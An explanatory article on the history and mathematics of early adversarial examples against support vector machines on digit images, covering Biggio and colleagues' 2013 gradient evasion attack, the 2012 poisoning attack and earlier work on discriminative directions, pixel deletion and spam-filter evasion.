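# Early adversarial examples against support vector machines on handwritten digits

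## Support vector machines, digit images and adversarial examples

In 2013, security researchers took an image of a handwritten 3 that a support vector machine classified correctly and changed its pixels step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's output, until the machine classified it as a 7. The final image only weakly resembled a 7, as Biggio, Corona and colleagues reported in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013; open copy 2017).

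Researchers call such an image an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone deliberately alters so that a classifier errs while the input's true class stays the same. The condition about the true class is needed because changing enough pixels can turn a 3 into a real 7, and then "7" is the right answer. The definition therefore depends on a judgement about which digit the image shows, and that judgement must come from outside the classifier.

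A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin to the training points, while allowing some points to violate that margin. It is much simpler than a modern neural network. The formula for its output fits on one line, and a person can evaluate it by hand for a small enough image.

### A digit as 784 numbers

The digit images are grids of 28 × 28 grey pixels, with levels from 0 to 255. Reading the grid row by row gives a vector of 784 numbers (the pixel in the third row and fifth column becomes entry 61), and dividing each number by 255 puts it between 0 and 1. Each image is then a point in a 784-dimensional space, and altering the image moves the point. The vector keeps every grey level but not the layout, so two vertically adjacent pixels are 28 entries apart.

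Most of the images come from MNIST, a benchmark assembled from digit collections of the US standards institute, NIST. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and half of each set comes from NIST's training data and half from NIST's test data, according to the Wikipedia article *MNIST database*. The article also reports at least four wrong labels in the original set. The older and smaller USPS set holds digits from US mail at 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 numbers per image.

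### The linear machine

For an image x, a linear SVM computes one real number,

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per pixel and b is a constant. The dot product w·x multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds up the results. This g is the discriminant function, and its sign gives the class: +1 if g(x) is zero or more, −1 if it is negative. In a machine that separates 3s from 7s, +1 might stand for 3 and −1 for 7. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where g(x) = 0. For a linear machine it is a flat sheet through pixel space, and w points straight across it.

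Many flat boundaries may separate the same training images. SVM training picks the one with the largest margin, defined here as the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. If we scale w and b so that g equals +1 or −1 at those points, the margin is 1/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w, so a wider margin means a smaller ‖w‖. *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) counts the gap on both sides of the boundary, which gives 2/‖w‖. Both definitions lead to the same boundary, but margins reported in different papers may differ by a factor of two.

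Real handwriting often refuses to separate cleanly. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, found that no flat boundary separated the USPS training digits without error, and their answer was the soft margin, which lets training points violate the margin at a price. In the form that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) give in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, training solves this problem:

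minimise ½ w·w + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

Here xᵢ is the i-th training image and yᵢ its label, +1 or −1. The slack ξᵢ measures how badly that image violates the margin. It is zero for an image on or beyond the margin on its own side, between 0 and 1 for one inside the margin but on the correct side, and above 1 for one that the machine misclassifies. The setting C controls how much weight violations get relative to the width of the margin. A large C reduces violations at the expense of a narrower margin, and a small C does the reverse. C matters for attacks as well as for accuracy, because a narrower margin means a longer w, which makes g change more steeply as pixels change.

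The solution has the form w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where each coefficient αᵢ lies between 0 and C. Most of these coefficients are usually zero. The training points with αᵢ above zero are the support vectors, and they lie on the margin or violate it. Removing all the other points and retraining gives the same boundary. On USPS, with 7,300 training images, Cortes and Vapnik counted an average of 200 support vectors per linear machine. The weight vector of a digit classifier is therefore a combination of a few hundred digit images, some added and some subtracted.

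In a two-pixel example, the training points are (1, 0) with label +1 and (0, 1) with label −1, and C is large enough that training permits no margin violations. The widest-margin solution is w = (1, −1) and b = 0, so g(x) is the first pixel minus the second. Both points are support vectors with α = 1, and the margin is 1/√2, about 0.71. Only the sign of g determines the class, not its size. A new image (0.8, 0.3) has g = 0.5 and goes to class +1. Changing it to (0.4, 0.5) makes g = −0.1 and moves it to class −1.

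### Kernels

Putting the special form of w back into the discriminant function gives g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b. The training images now enter only through dot products with x, and one can swap the dot product for another similarity function k, the kernel:

g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b.

Three kernels cover nearly all the work on digits:

- the linear kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = x·xᵢ, which gives back the flat boundary;
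- the polynomial kernel of degree p, k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ, where c is a constant;
- the RBF (radial basis function) kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), where γ sets how fast similarity fades with distance.

A suitable kernel can replace the dot product because it is itself a dot product in another space. In Burges's example with two-pixel images, (x·x′)² equals the ordinary dot product of the two images after each (x₁, x₂) is mapped to the triple (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). The SVM separates the triples with a flat boundary, which is generally curved in the original pixel space. For 16 × 16 images, the new space has 183,181,376 dimensions with the fourth power of the dot product and infinitely many with the RBF kernel, but the SVM never has to compute the coordinates. Training widens the margin in this new space, but an attacker changes the pixels, and a wide margin in the new space does not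 by itself guarantee a wide gap in pixel space.

In the two-pixel example, with the same two training points and an RBF kernel, the image (0.8, 0.3) gets g ≈ 0.64 at γ = 1 but only about 0.27 at γ = 10, because its similarity even to the nearby training point has dropped. Far from every training point, the kernel terms all approach zero and g approaches b. Values of γ are not always comparable between papers, since some put γ/2 or 1/(2σ²) in the exponent where others put γ.

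### Why digits were the showcase

Digit recognition was a practical problem in the 1990s, and researchers compared rival methods on shared test sets. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten SVMs, one per digit, and assigned each test image to the digit whose SVM gave the largest output. The linear version misclassified 12.0% of the 2,000 USPS test images. Polynomial kernels of degree 2 to 7 reduced the error rate to between 4.2% and 4.7%. The rate was 5.1% for LeNet1, a neural network designed specifically for digits, and 16% to 17% for decision trees. Human error on the same data was 2.5% in an earlier study.

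They also ran one experiment on a larger set of 28 × 28 digits, which they call the NIST database, though it has the same sizes and half-and-half composition as MNIST. A fourth-degree polynomial kernel with no pre-processing reached 1.1% error there. According to the article *MNIST database*, the creators' original paper reported an SVM error rate of 0.8% on MNIST itself. By 2002, SVM researchers had also built into training the fact that a slightly shifted digit is still the same digit. These older results explain why an SVM on digits was a respectable target in 2013.

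Support vector machines impressed people at the time as a general-purpose method because they did not rely on how the pixels were arranged. Cortes and Vapnik quote the organisers of the 1994 benchmark, who remarked that the classifier would do as well if the pixels of every image were scrambled with the same permutation. This also means that nothing in the formula for g represents a stroke, a loop or a corner, and low test error does not guarantee that the boundary follows the features people use to tell a 3 from a 7.

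These error rates are all averages over unaltered digits. An error of 1.1% on 10,000 test images means about 110 mistakes on digits whose writers were not trying to fool a classifier. There are roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible grey-scale images of 28 × 28 pixels, and the test set samples only the tiny fraction that handwriting produces. Biggio and colleagues point out that training constrains g very little in regions where real data hardly ever occur. An attacker can use images from those regions, and an average over ordinary digits does not show how the classifier handles them.

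### How big is a change?

The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Calling it "small" requires a measure of its size, and three are in common use. The L1 size is the sum of the absolute pixel changes, the L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, and the L∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single pixel. Moving the two-pixel image from (0.8, 0.3) to (0.4, 0.5) is a perturbation of (−0.4, +0.2), with L1 size 0.6, L2 size √0.20 ≈ 0.45 and L∞ size 0.4.

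With two pixels the three numbers are close together. With 784 they come apart:

| Change to a 28 × 28 image | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every pixel by 0.01 | 7.84 | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Measured by L1, the faint change to every pixel is nearly eight times as large as the other change, but measured by L∞ it is only a hundredth as large. A claim that a classifier withstands changes "up to 0.3" is therefore meaningless unless it specifies the measure. The 2013 digit attack used L1, which Biggio and colleagues treat as the total change in grey level.

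### Evasion and poisoning

The 2013 attack is an evasion attack, in which the attacker alters an input so that a fixed, already trained classifier misclassifies it. In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead alters the training data so that the resulting classifier performs worse. People often, and understandably, confuse the 2013 paper with *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012). Biggio, Nelson and Laskov also co-wrote the 2013 paper. In both papers, the attack uses a gradient and targets a linear SVM with C = 1 trained on 100 MNIST digits, and both include pictures of a digit before and after the attack.

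In the 2012 attack by Biggio and colleagues, the attacker copies a digit, such as a 7, mislabels it as a 1, adds it to the training set and retrains the SVM. The attacker then changes the image's pixels slightly in the direction that most increases the retrained SVM's loss on a separate validation set of 500 digits, and repeats the cycle. Biggio and colleagues tested this on 7 against 1, 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the classification error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied a lot between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. The poisoned images came to look more like the digits they were labelled as. For example, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

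The altered 7 from 2012 is a training example that moves the SVM's boundary, causing errors on unaltered test digits. It shows that a single point has a large effect on the boundary when the training set is small. The altered 3 from 2013 crosses the boundary without moving it, so every other digit keeps its class. Only this second kind of attack tests the boundary that an SVM learns from clean data.

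### What the attacker knows

An evasion attack is more alarming when the attacker needs less knowledge to carry it out. Biggio and colleagues define two levels of knowledge. Under perfect knowledge, the attacker knows how images become vectors, the type of classifier, and the trained classifier itself, including w and b or the support vectors and their coefficients. The attacker can therefore compute g and its gradient exactly for any image. Under limited knowledge, the attacker still knows the vector format and the type of classifier but has neither the trained classifier nor its training data. The attacker can instead collect fresh examples of the same kind and train a surrogate classifier on them. If the target will classify queries, the attacker can use its answers as labels for these examples. The attacker then attacks the surrogate in the hope that the result transfers, meaning that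 it also fools the target.

The 2013 digit experiment assumed that the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. This is the right assumption for finding weaknesses in a decision boundary, because the attacker won't miss one through lack of knowledge. Whether an outsider using a surrogate model could exploit the same weaknesses depends on how closely the surrogate's boundary matches the target's.

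## Earlier studies of worst-case and directed changes to inputs, 2001 to 2010

By 2010 the main components of the 2013 attack already existed, although who first combined them is disputed. Researchers had worked out which direction to move an input to change a kernel classifier's answer. They had moved images of digits in such a direction, trained digit classifiers to withstand an adversary who deletes pixels, and got spam past linear filters by adding a few words. Most of them were not trying to break a digit classifier, and their measurements reflected their other aims.

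### The direction towards the other class

Golland's *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001) described an RBF classifier from brain imaging that separated the hippocampus shapes of schizophrenia patients from those of healthy controls. The classifier assigned labels but did not show medical researchers how the shapes differed. Golland therefore looked for the small change that makes an input look more like the other group, with as little irrelevant change as possible.

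Let Φ(x) be the point for input x in the kernel's space, so that g(x) = w·Φ(x) + b. Only the part of Φ(x) that lies along w affects g, so any movement perpendicular to w is "irrelevant". An ideal change would move Φ(x) only along w. With a nonlinear kernel this is usually impossible, because the points Φ(x) fill only a thin surface in the kernel's space, and a point slightly further along w may not correspond to any input. Golland instead chooses the small input step that moves Φ(x) in the direction closest to w.

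Suppose the input moves from x to x + d, where d is a tiny step of fixed length. Its image in the kernel's space moves by z = Φ(x + d) − Φ(x), and this displacement splits into two parts at right angles to each other:

- p = ((z·w)/‖w‖²) w, the part along w, which changes g;
- e = z − p, the remainder, which leaves g alone.

By Pythagoras, ‖e‖² = z·z − (z·w)²/‖w‖², and the best d is the one that makes this as small as possible. Nobody has to compute Φ to find it. For a tiny step, z·w is just the change in g, which equals ∇g(x)·d. The squared length z·z equals dᵀHd, where H is a matrix with entries Hᵢⱼ = ∂²k(u, v)/∂uᵢ∂vⱼ, evaluated at u = v = x. Putting the two together gives

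‖e‖² = dᵀQd, with Q = H − ∇g(x)∇g(x)ᵀ/‖w‖².

Among steps d of a fixed length, dᵀQd is smallest when d points along the eigenvector of Q with the smallest eigenvalue. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. The step can go either way along this direction, and Golland chooses the way that moves g towards the other class. For a 28 × 28 image, Q would have 784 rows and columns, and it generally differs for every image.

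With a linear or RBF kernel the problem collapses. H is then a multiple of the identity matrix, namely I for the linear kernel and 2γI for the RBF kernel, so every step of a given length moves Φ(x) equally far. Since z·z is the same whichever way d points, the remainder is smallest when the change in g is largest, and that happens along the gradient. For the linear kernel the gradient is w itself and the remainder is exactly zero. For the RBF kernel it is

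∇g(x) = 2γ Σᵢ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x),

which points towards nearby support vectors of the positive class and away from those of the negative class. Here the remainder does not vanish. In the two-pixel RBF machine with γ = 1, even the best step from (0.8, 0.3) puts only about half of its squared length along w.

Polynomial kernels don't simplify in this way. For k(x, x′) = (x·x′ + 1)ᵖ with p of 2 or more,

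H = p(1 + ‖x‖²)ᵖ⁻¹ I + p(p − 1)(1 + ‖x‖²)ᵖ⁻² xxᵀ.

The second term makes Φ(x) move further when d points along x, which amounts to changing the contrast of the whole image. The squared distance Φ(x) moves is then up to nearly p times what it would be for an equally long step at right angles to x. The eigenvector accounts for this extra movement, but the gradient does not. If we retrain the two-pixel machine with p = 2, the gradient at (0.8, 0.3) raises the second pixel by 0.72 for every 1 that the first pixel loses, while Golland's direction raises it by 1.02. The two directions are about ten degrees apart.

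With any kernel, an attacker who wants to reduce g as fast as possible for a given L2 change follows the gradient. Golland had a different goal, but she arrived at the same direction for two of the three common kernels.

She tried the method on artificial data from two overlapping clouds of points, using a linear, a quadratic and an RBF classifier. All three agreed on the boundary and the direction when there were enough training points to determine the boundary, but they disagreed when there were few, because the boundary then depended on the choice of kernel. In the hippocampus data, the direction mostly deformed the bulbous head of the hippocampus, with opposite signs for a patient and a control. The next four support vectors in each group gave nearly the same deformation.

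Golland did not follow the direction until a label changed. She calls a change irrelevant if it is irrelevant to the classifier, so her derivation gives no reason to expect that the result would look right to a person. Few people could tell whether a patient's altered hippocampus really resembles a control's. The 2013 attack, whose creators cite her work as their inspiration, altered images of digits, and anyone can check whether those look right.

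### Digits edited to explain a classifier

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, altered images of digits to explain a classifier's decisions. They trained an RBF SVM to separate 2s from 8s on 100 USPS images. It made no errors on those images and misclassified 5% of another 100. For each digit, they then sought the gradient of the probability that it belongs to the other class.

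An SVM does not output a probability, and its gradient may point the wrong way beyond the outermost training points, where the decision function g flattens out. Baehrens and colleagues therefore approximated the SVM with a Parzen window classifier. It places a Gaussian bump on every training image and estimates the probability of "8" at any point as the share of the total height that comes from images the SVM labels 8. They chose the width of the bumps so that the approximation matched the SVM, and the two disagreed on 2% of the test digits. Starting from a digit, they computed the approximation's gradient once and took several equal steps along it.

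Some 2s gained the missing lines of an 8, while others also needed lines erased. Some 8s never turned into 2s, and Baehrens and colleagues suggest this was probably because they lay deep inside the cloud of 8s. The vectors were less distinct on test digits than on training digits. One training "2" was actually a dash included by mistake, but its vector still marked what to add and remove.

The procedure behind these pictures is close to that of the 2013 experiment, but the pictures support a different interpretation. If the edit draws the missing half of an 8, "8" is the right answer for the edited image, so the image is not an adversarial example. The evidence is also limited to selected pictures, with no count of how many digits changed class. The 2% disagreement was measured on real digits, so it does not show how well the imitation matches the SVM on the artificial digits along the path,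 where training data constrain both much less.

### Distortions chosen in advance

Digit researchers had long known of changes that ought not to matter, such as shifting a digit by one pixel. Chapelle and Scholkopf, in *Incorporating Invariances in Nonlinear Support Vector Machines*, published in 2001, trained SVMs to ignore them. For each training image xᵢ they took the difference between the shifted and the original image. This difference is the tangent vector tᵢ, which gives the direction in which a shift moves that image through pixel space. Adding tᵢ to the image changes a linear machine's output by w·tᵢ, so the shift has no effect if w is at right angles to tᵢ. Training therefore minimises

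(1 − λ)‖w‖² + λ Σᵢ (w·tᵢ)², subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

At λ = 0 this is the ordinary SVM without slack, and as λ approaches 1 the shift penalty dominates. Others had already proposed the linear version, which Chapelle and Scholkopf extended to nonlinear kernels. Because n training images span at most n dimensions of the kernel's space, one of their two methods represents each image by n coordinates and trains a linear SVM on them with the same penalty.

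The usual alternative was to add shifted copies to the training set. This has a limited effect in an SVM, because an image far from the margin does not become a support vector and neither does its copy. On a toy problem with 30 training points and a circular boundary, where small rotations should not change a point's class, the test error was 6.25% for a plain SVM, 3.87% with rotated copies and 1.11% with the penalty. On USPS, Chapelle and Scholkopf separated the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 with a third-degree polynomial kernel and training sets of 317 images. In their plot of the error rates, the penalty again did better than shifted copies. Horizontal shifts helped more than vertical ones, perhaps because the USPS digits were already centred vertically.

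These results concern accuracy on ordinary digits. Chapelle and Scholkopf did not test other distortions, but their effect in the linear case follows from the objective above. The penalty restricts w only along the listed tangent vectors. A perturbation of L2 size s that points against w still lowers g by s‖w‖, however small every w·tᵢ has become. The ordinary SVM already has the smallest ‖w‖ that satisfies the constraints, so the extra penalty cannot reduce ‖w‖ and may increase it. Protecting against shifts may therefore narrow the margin in other directions.

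This trade-off appears in the two-pixel machine with training points (1, 0) and (0, 1) when changes to the first pixel are known to be harmless. As λ approaches 1, the solution moves from w = (1, −1) to w = (0, −2), with b = 1. At that limit, changing the first pixel has no effect, but the distance from each training point to the boundary has dropped from about 0.71 to 0.5, and an attacker needs to change only the second pixel.

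### An adversary who deletes pixels

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier against the most damaging change to its inputs, which a list of harmless distortions does not identify. They considered features that are present in training but missing later, such as dead camera pixels or words that no longer appear in spam. Because they could not know which features would be missing, they assumed the worst case and let an adversary set up to K features of every training example to zero.

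In their min-max problem, the classifier chooses w to minimise

½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over mᵢ of [1 − yᵢw·(xᵢ ∘ (1 − mᵢ))]₊.

Here mᵢ is a vector of zeros and ones with exactly K ones, which mark the deleted pixels of image i. The symbol ∘ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and [t]₊ is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise. The bracket is the slack ξᵢ of the ordinary soft-margin problem, computed on the most damaging version of the image instead of the original. (They handle b as the weight of an extra feature that the adversary may not delete.)

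The inner maximum is easy to compute for a linear machine, even though there are too many ways to delete 50 of 784 pixels to check each one. Pixel j contributes yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ to the correct answer, and the adversary deletes the K pixels with the largest contributions. In the linear two-pixel machine with w = (1, −1), the image (0.8, 0.3) has contributions of 0.8 and −0.3, so an adversary with K = 1 removes the first pixel and g drops from 0.5 to −0.3. Globerson and Roweis used linear-programming duality to turn the problem into a single quadratic programme, which they could solve for roughly a thousand images with a thousand features each. They left kernels as an open problem, because deleting a pixel changes the kernel function itself.

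The digit experiment used the 12 pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 against 9 and 3 against 5, on which a linear SVM had an error rate above 5%. Each training set had 50 images per digit. Another 200 images were used for tuning and 300 for testing, and the experiment was repeated on 20 random subsets. The robust machine and the standard SVM were both trained on intact digits, then tested on images with between 0 and 150 pixels deleted. The results, plotted as curves without printed error rates, show that the robust machine's performance degraded less than the standard SVM's as more pixels were deleted. For 4 against 7 with 50 deleted pixels, performance improved as K rose to 25.

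Globerson and Roweis used an adversary only in training. In testing, they deleted pixels at random, so these curves measure tolerance of faulty pixels rather than the damage an adversary could do to a digit classifier. The standard SVM was never tested on the deletions that would have harmed it most, and a worst-case attack on the same images would have done at least as much damage.

Three pictures show digits after the adversary deleted the 50 pixels from each that would most harm the robust machine. A 5 became something close to a 3, an 8 came to resemble a 5, and a 9 was "distorted to look very much like a" 7, since erasing part of the loop of a 9 leaves a 7. These worst-case deletions made the digits look like other digits to a person as well, the reverse of the 2013 result. It is unclear from the pictures whether this was due to the robust training or to the adversary being limited to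 erasing ink.

Globerson and Roweis, with two co-authors, later repeated the digit experiment in a chapter of *Dataset Shift*, edited by Quiñonero Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2008). The chapter links deletion to the work on shifted digits by treating each training image as a cloud containing the image and all its versions with K pixels missing, and requiring a margin for the whole cloud. It also reports exact figures for spam. After training on 4,000 emails from one inbox, the standard SVM correctly classified 77.20% of 7,500 emails from three other inboxes, and the robust machine 86.63%. Nobody had deleted words from those emails, so the gain came from handling differences between inboxes.

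Dekel, Shamir and Xiao (2009), in *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features*, pursued the same idea with a different remedy. They capped the size of each weight, which forces a linear classifier to rely on many features. In an artificial test, they generated data with 20 ordinary features, flipped 20% of the labels, and added two features that repeated the label. The standard SVM put essentially all its weight on these two features. When both were deleted at test time, its error rate was 0.477, barely better than guessing, while that of the robust classifier was 0.22.

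Dekel and colleagues tested all 45 pairs of digits from both USPS and MNIST, and again plotted the results. Their classifiers beat the standard SVM and an improved version of the Globerson and Roweis method. In describing the set-up, they remark that when every MNIST pixel counted equally, a small number of deletions was enough for the adversary to "completely devastate" the SVM and the robust classifiers alike. They therefore made informative pixels count for more against the adversary's limit, on the grounds that an engineer could protect those pixels with better sensors. That reasoning suits faulty hardware, but someone editing an image file can change any pixel equally easily, so the equal-weight version they set aside is more relevant to the 2013 attack. It suggests that linear digit classifiers were fragile well before 2013, although they give no figure for it and did not check whether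 people could still read the digits.

### Evading spam filters

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) studied spam filtering, where the adversary was real, and modelled it as a game between a filter and a spammer who knows everything about the filter. The filter was naive Bayes, which treats the words of a message as independent evidence. Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail, and the filter compares the sum with a threshold. This makes it a linear classifier whose inputs are words instead of pixels.

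The spammer assigns a cost to every possible change of a feature and looks for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that brings the sum below the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the result the minimum cost camouflage. It is the message nearest to the original, with distance measured in cost, that the filter would let through. If we measure distance by L1 size instead, the same definition describes the smallest perturbation that changes a digit's class. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard when each feature either changes or doesn't, but rounding the contributions to whole numbers allows an efficient approximation. The spammer sends the camouflaged message only if getting through is worth more than the changes cost.

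In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek objected that a spammer rarely has perfect knowledge of a filter, and gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering a linear classifier. In a companion paper from 2005, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they measured how well a spammer could evade a filter by adding words that it associates with legitimate mail. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages, one using naive Bayes and the other using maximum entropy (logistic regression), which, like an SVM, models the class boundary directly.

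Adding random dictionary words to spam messages made them look more like spam. Words common in news articles or Usenet posts but rare in spam worked much better, and spammers could find them without access to the filter. A spammer who could send test messages did better still. The spammer starts with a legitimate message and changes it into a spam message one word at a time until the filter classifies it as spam. The last two versions lie on either side of the decision boundary. The spammer then tests a candidate word by adding it to the version just on the spam side. A good word may make the filter classify that message as legitimate again.

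The table gives Lowd and Meek's estimates of how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No test messages | 112 | 149 |
| First good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms, but it was easier to fool once the spammer could query it. Some of its weights were much larger, and its single best word supplied 63% of what the median blocked message needed to get through, against 13% for naive Bayes. Training it to keep its weights smaller forced attacks to use 60% to 100% more words, though it remained easier to fool than naive Bayes. In a preliminary test, retraining on altered messages restored both filters to roughly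 their original performance, at least until spammers found new words.

Adding nine words to a spam email leaves the sales pitch intact, so the email is still spam. The spammer has a reason to preserve the pitch because, as Dalvi and colleagues note, an email that no longer helps to sell the product is useless to its sender. An attacker altering a handwritten 3 has no similar reason to keep the digit recognizable. The attacker can only change the same pixels that make it a 3, and the experimenter has to set any limit on the change.

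## The 2013 demonstration: a 3 that a linear SVM reads as a 7

In the 2013 attack, that limit is a single number, d_max, the greatest distance the attacker may move an image from the original. The only other condition Biggio and colleagues set is that every pixel stays within its normal range. They were mainly interested in malicious PDF files and included the digits as a "toy example" because readers can see what the attack does.

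Work on PDF files also led them to use the gradient. Biggio and Roli recount in *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, that Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov had tried to evade an RBF SVM that detected PDF malware, and that their most aggressive strategy worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the kernel's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. Biggio and Roli object that the strategy was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence about how an attack designed for a curved boundary would perform. Such an attack doesn't need to invert the transformation, because the gradient of g already gives the direction in which the output changes fastest. Golland had used the same idea to explain a classifier's decisions. Šrndić and Laskov became co-authors of the paper on the new attack, which Biggio and colleagues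 presented at a machine-learning conference in Prague in September 2013.

### What the attacker minimises

Let x⁰ be the original image, which the SVM correctly puts in class +1. The attacker looks for the image x that solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

In the paper, +1 means "malicious" and −1 means "legitimate", so the 3 stands in for malware and the 7 for a harmless file. The distance d can be any measure that reflects the attacker's effort. Biggio and colleagues used the L1 norm of the change for both digits and PDF files.

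An attack succeeds as soon as g falls below zero, but Biggio and colleagues wanted g as low as possible, because a defender can correct a slightly negative g by lowering the threshold a little. In the two-pixel machine with g(x) equal to the first pixel minus the second, the image (0.8, 0.3) has g = 0.5. Changing it to (0.54, 0.55), an L1 distance of 0.51, makes g = −0.01, but a defender who lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.05 will classify it correctly again. With an L1 distance of 0.8, the attacker can reach (0.4, 0.7), where g = −0.3. A threshold low enough to classify that image correctly would also misclassify every genuine member of the other class with g between −0.3 and 0.

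In their 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues say that this goal gives a "worst-case bound" for the classifier under attack, but this is true only if the attacker finds the lowest g within the budget. Finding it is easy for a linear machine with an L1 budget. The attacker changes the pixel with the largest weight as far as its range allows, then does the same with the next largest, until the budget runs out. For a curved g, the search may end in a local minimum while a better attack exists, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the classifier is safe.

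Other researchers look for the smallest change that flips the label, which became the usual approach in work on neural networks from 2014. Biggio and Roli think that minimal changes are good for measuring how sensitive a classifier is, while confident errors are better for testing security, ideally over a range of limits on the size of the change. An attack that aims for a confident error keeps altering the digit up to the limit even after it crosses the decision boundary, so the final image differs from the original more than it needs to for the label to flip.

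### When the gradient runs out

Gradient descent on g works only where g has a slope. With an RBF kernel, g flattens toward the constant b far from all the training points. If b is positive, an image can move away from every training example of its own class and still get stuck on a plateau where the SVM assigns it to that class. Biggio and colleagues illustrate this with plots of two-dimensional data. Points evade the classifier by moving outside the boundary when it encloses the malicious class, but when it encloses the legitimate class, some points move into regions without data and never cross it.

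Regions with few training points are also a problem for an attacker who has only a surrogate classifier. The data there does little to constrain g, so the surrogate and the target may disagree.

To steer the attack towards places where real examples of the other class occur, Biggio and colleagues add a second term to the objective:

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n images that the classifier labels −1, which are the 7s in the digit experiment. Here k is not the SVM's kernel but a bump centred on each 7, much like the bumps in the Parzen window method of Baehrens and colleagues. The sum is large where there are many 7s nearby, so minimising F means lowering g and approaching real 7s at the same time. The bandwidth h sets the width of the bumps and λ sets how much they count. At λ = 0 the attack follows g alone.

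Biggio and colleagues call this the mimicry term, after attacks on computer networks that disguise malicious packets as normal traffic. The bumps use the same L1 distance as the budget, so each has the form exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖₁/h). Differentiating this with respect to one pixel gives the bump's height divided by h, with a sign that depends on whether the pixel is lighter or darker than in that 7. Each 7 therefore pulls every differing pixel towards its own value, and nearby 7s pull harder. The formula in the paper has the difference x − xᵢ where the derivative has only its sign, which matters to anyone who programs the attack from the text. For the term to have a noticeable effect, λ/(nh) should be at least comparable to the range of values g takes.

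With mimicry, the attack no longer takes the fastest path to lowering g. In the 2014 chapter, Biggio and colleagues add that mimicry may also make the attack miss successful evasions in empty regions, especially when the attacker can make only small changes. Biggio's 2022 lecture slides, *Evasion Attacks / Adversarial Examples*, describe a later alternative that starts the search from an example of the target class and needs no density estimate.

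### The algorithm, line by line

The attack takes the original image, a step length t, the weight λ and a small positive constant ε, and then repeats a short loop:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current image, which is ∇g minus λ times the gradient of the estimated density of 7s, and scale it to length 1.
2. Subtract t times this vector from the image.
3. If the image is now further than d_max from the original, move it back to the edge of the allowed region.
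4. Stop if the stopping rule holds, and otherwise return to step 1.

Suppose we run this attack on the two-pixel image (0.8, 0.3) with λ = 0, t = 0.1 and an L1 budget of 0.8. The gradient of g is (1, −1) everywhere, so each gradient step darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by about 0.07, and g falls by about 0.14. After three gradient steps g is 0.08, and after the fourth it is −0.07, so the label has changed. The sixth would take the L1 size of the change to 0.85, which is over budget, so step 3 of the loop moves the image back to (0.4, 0.7), where g = −0.3. A seventh ends at the same place, so the attack can't lower g any further and should stop.

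The stopping rule printed in the paper, F(new) − F(old) < ε, would have ended the attack long before that. Each successful descent step lowers F, so the difference is negative and therefore less than any positive ε. In the two-pixel example, the loop would end after one step, with g at 0.36 and the label unchanged. The intended rule must be F(old) − F(new) < ε, which ends the attack when a step lowers F by less than ε. The 2014 chapter repeats the error. It also prints a rule of the same form for its poisoning attack, but there the rule is correct because that attack uses ascent instead of descent. The digit experiment ran for 500 iterations, so the code evidently did not follow the printed rule.

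### The gradient for each kernel

For any SVM, the gradient of g is ∇g(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ), where k is now the SVM's own kernel again. The attacker needs only the derivative of the kernel with respect to the image under attack:

| Kernel | ∇k(x, xᵢ) |
|---|---|
| Linear, x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial, (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ | p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| RBF, exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ) |

For the linear SVM, the gradient of g is always w, so the attacker computes it once, and the same direction lowers g from every starting image. The descent can't get stuck on a plateau and ends only when the pixels reach their limits or the budget runs out.

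With a polynomial kernel, the attack direction is also a weighted sum of training digits, but each support vector's weight is proportional to a power of its dot product with the current image x. The direction therefore changes as the image changes, and the attacker must recompute it at every step.

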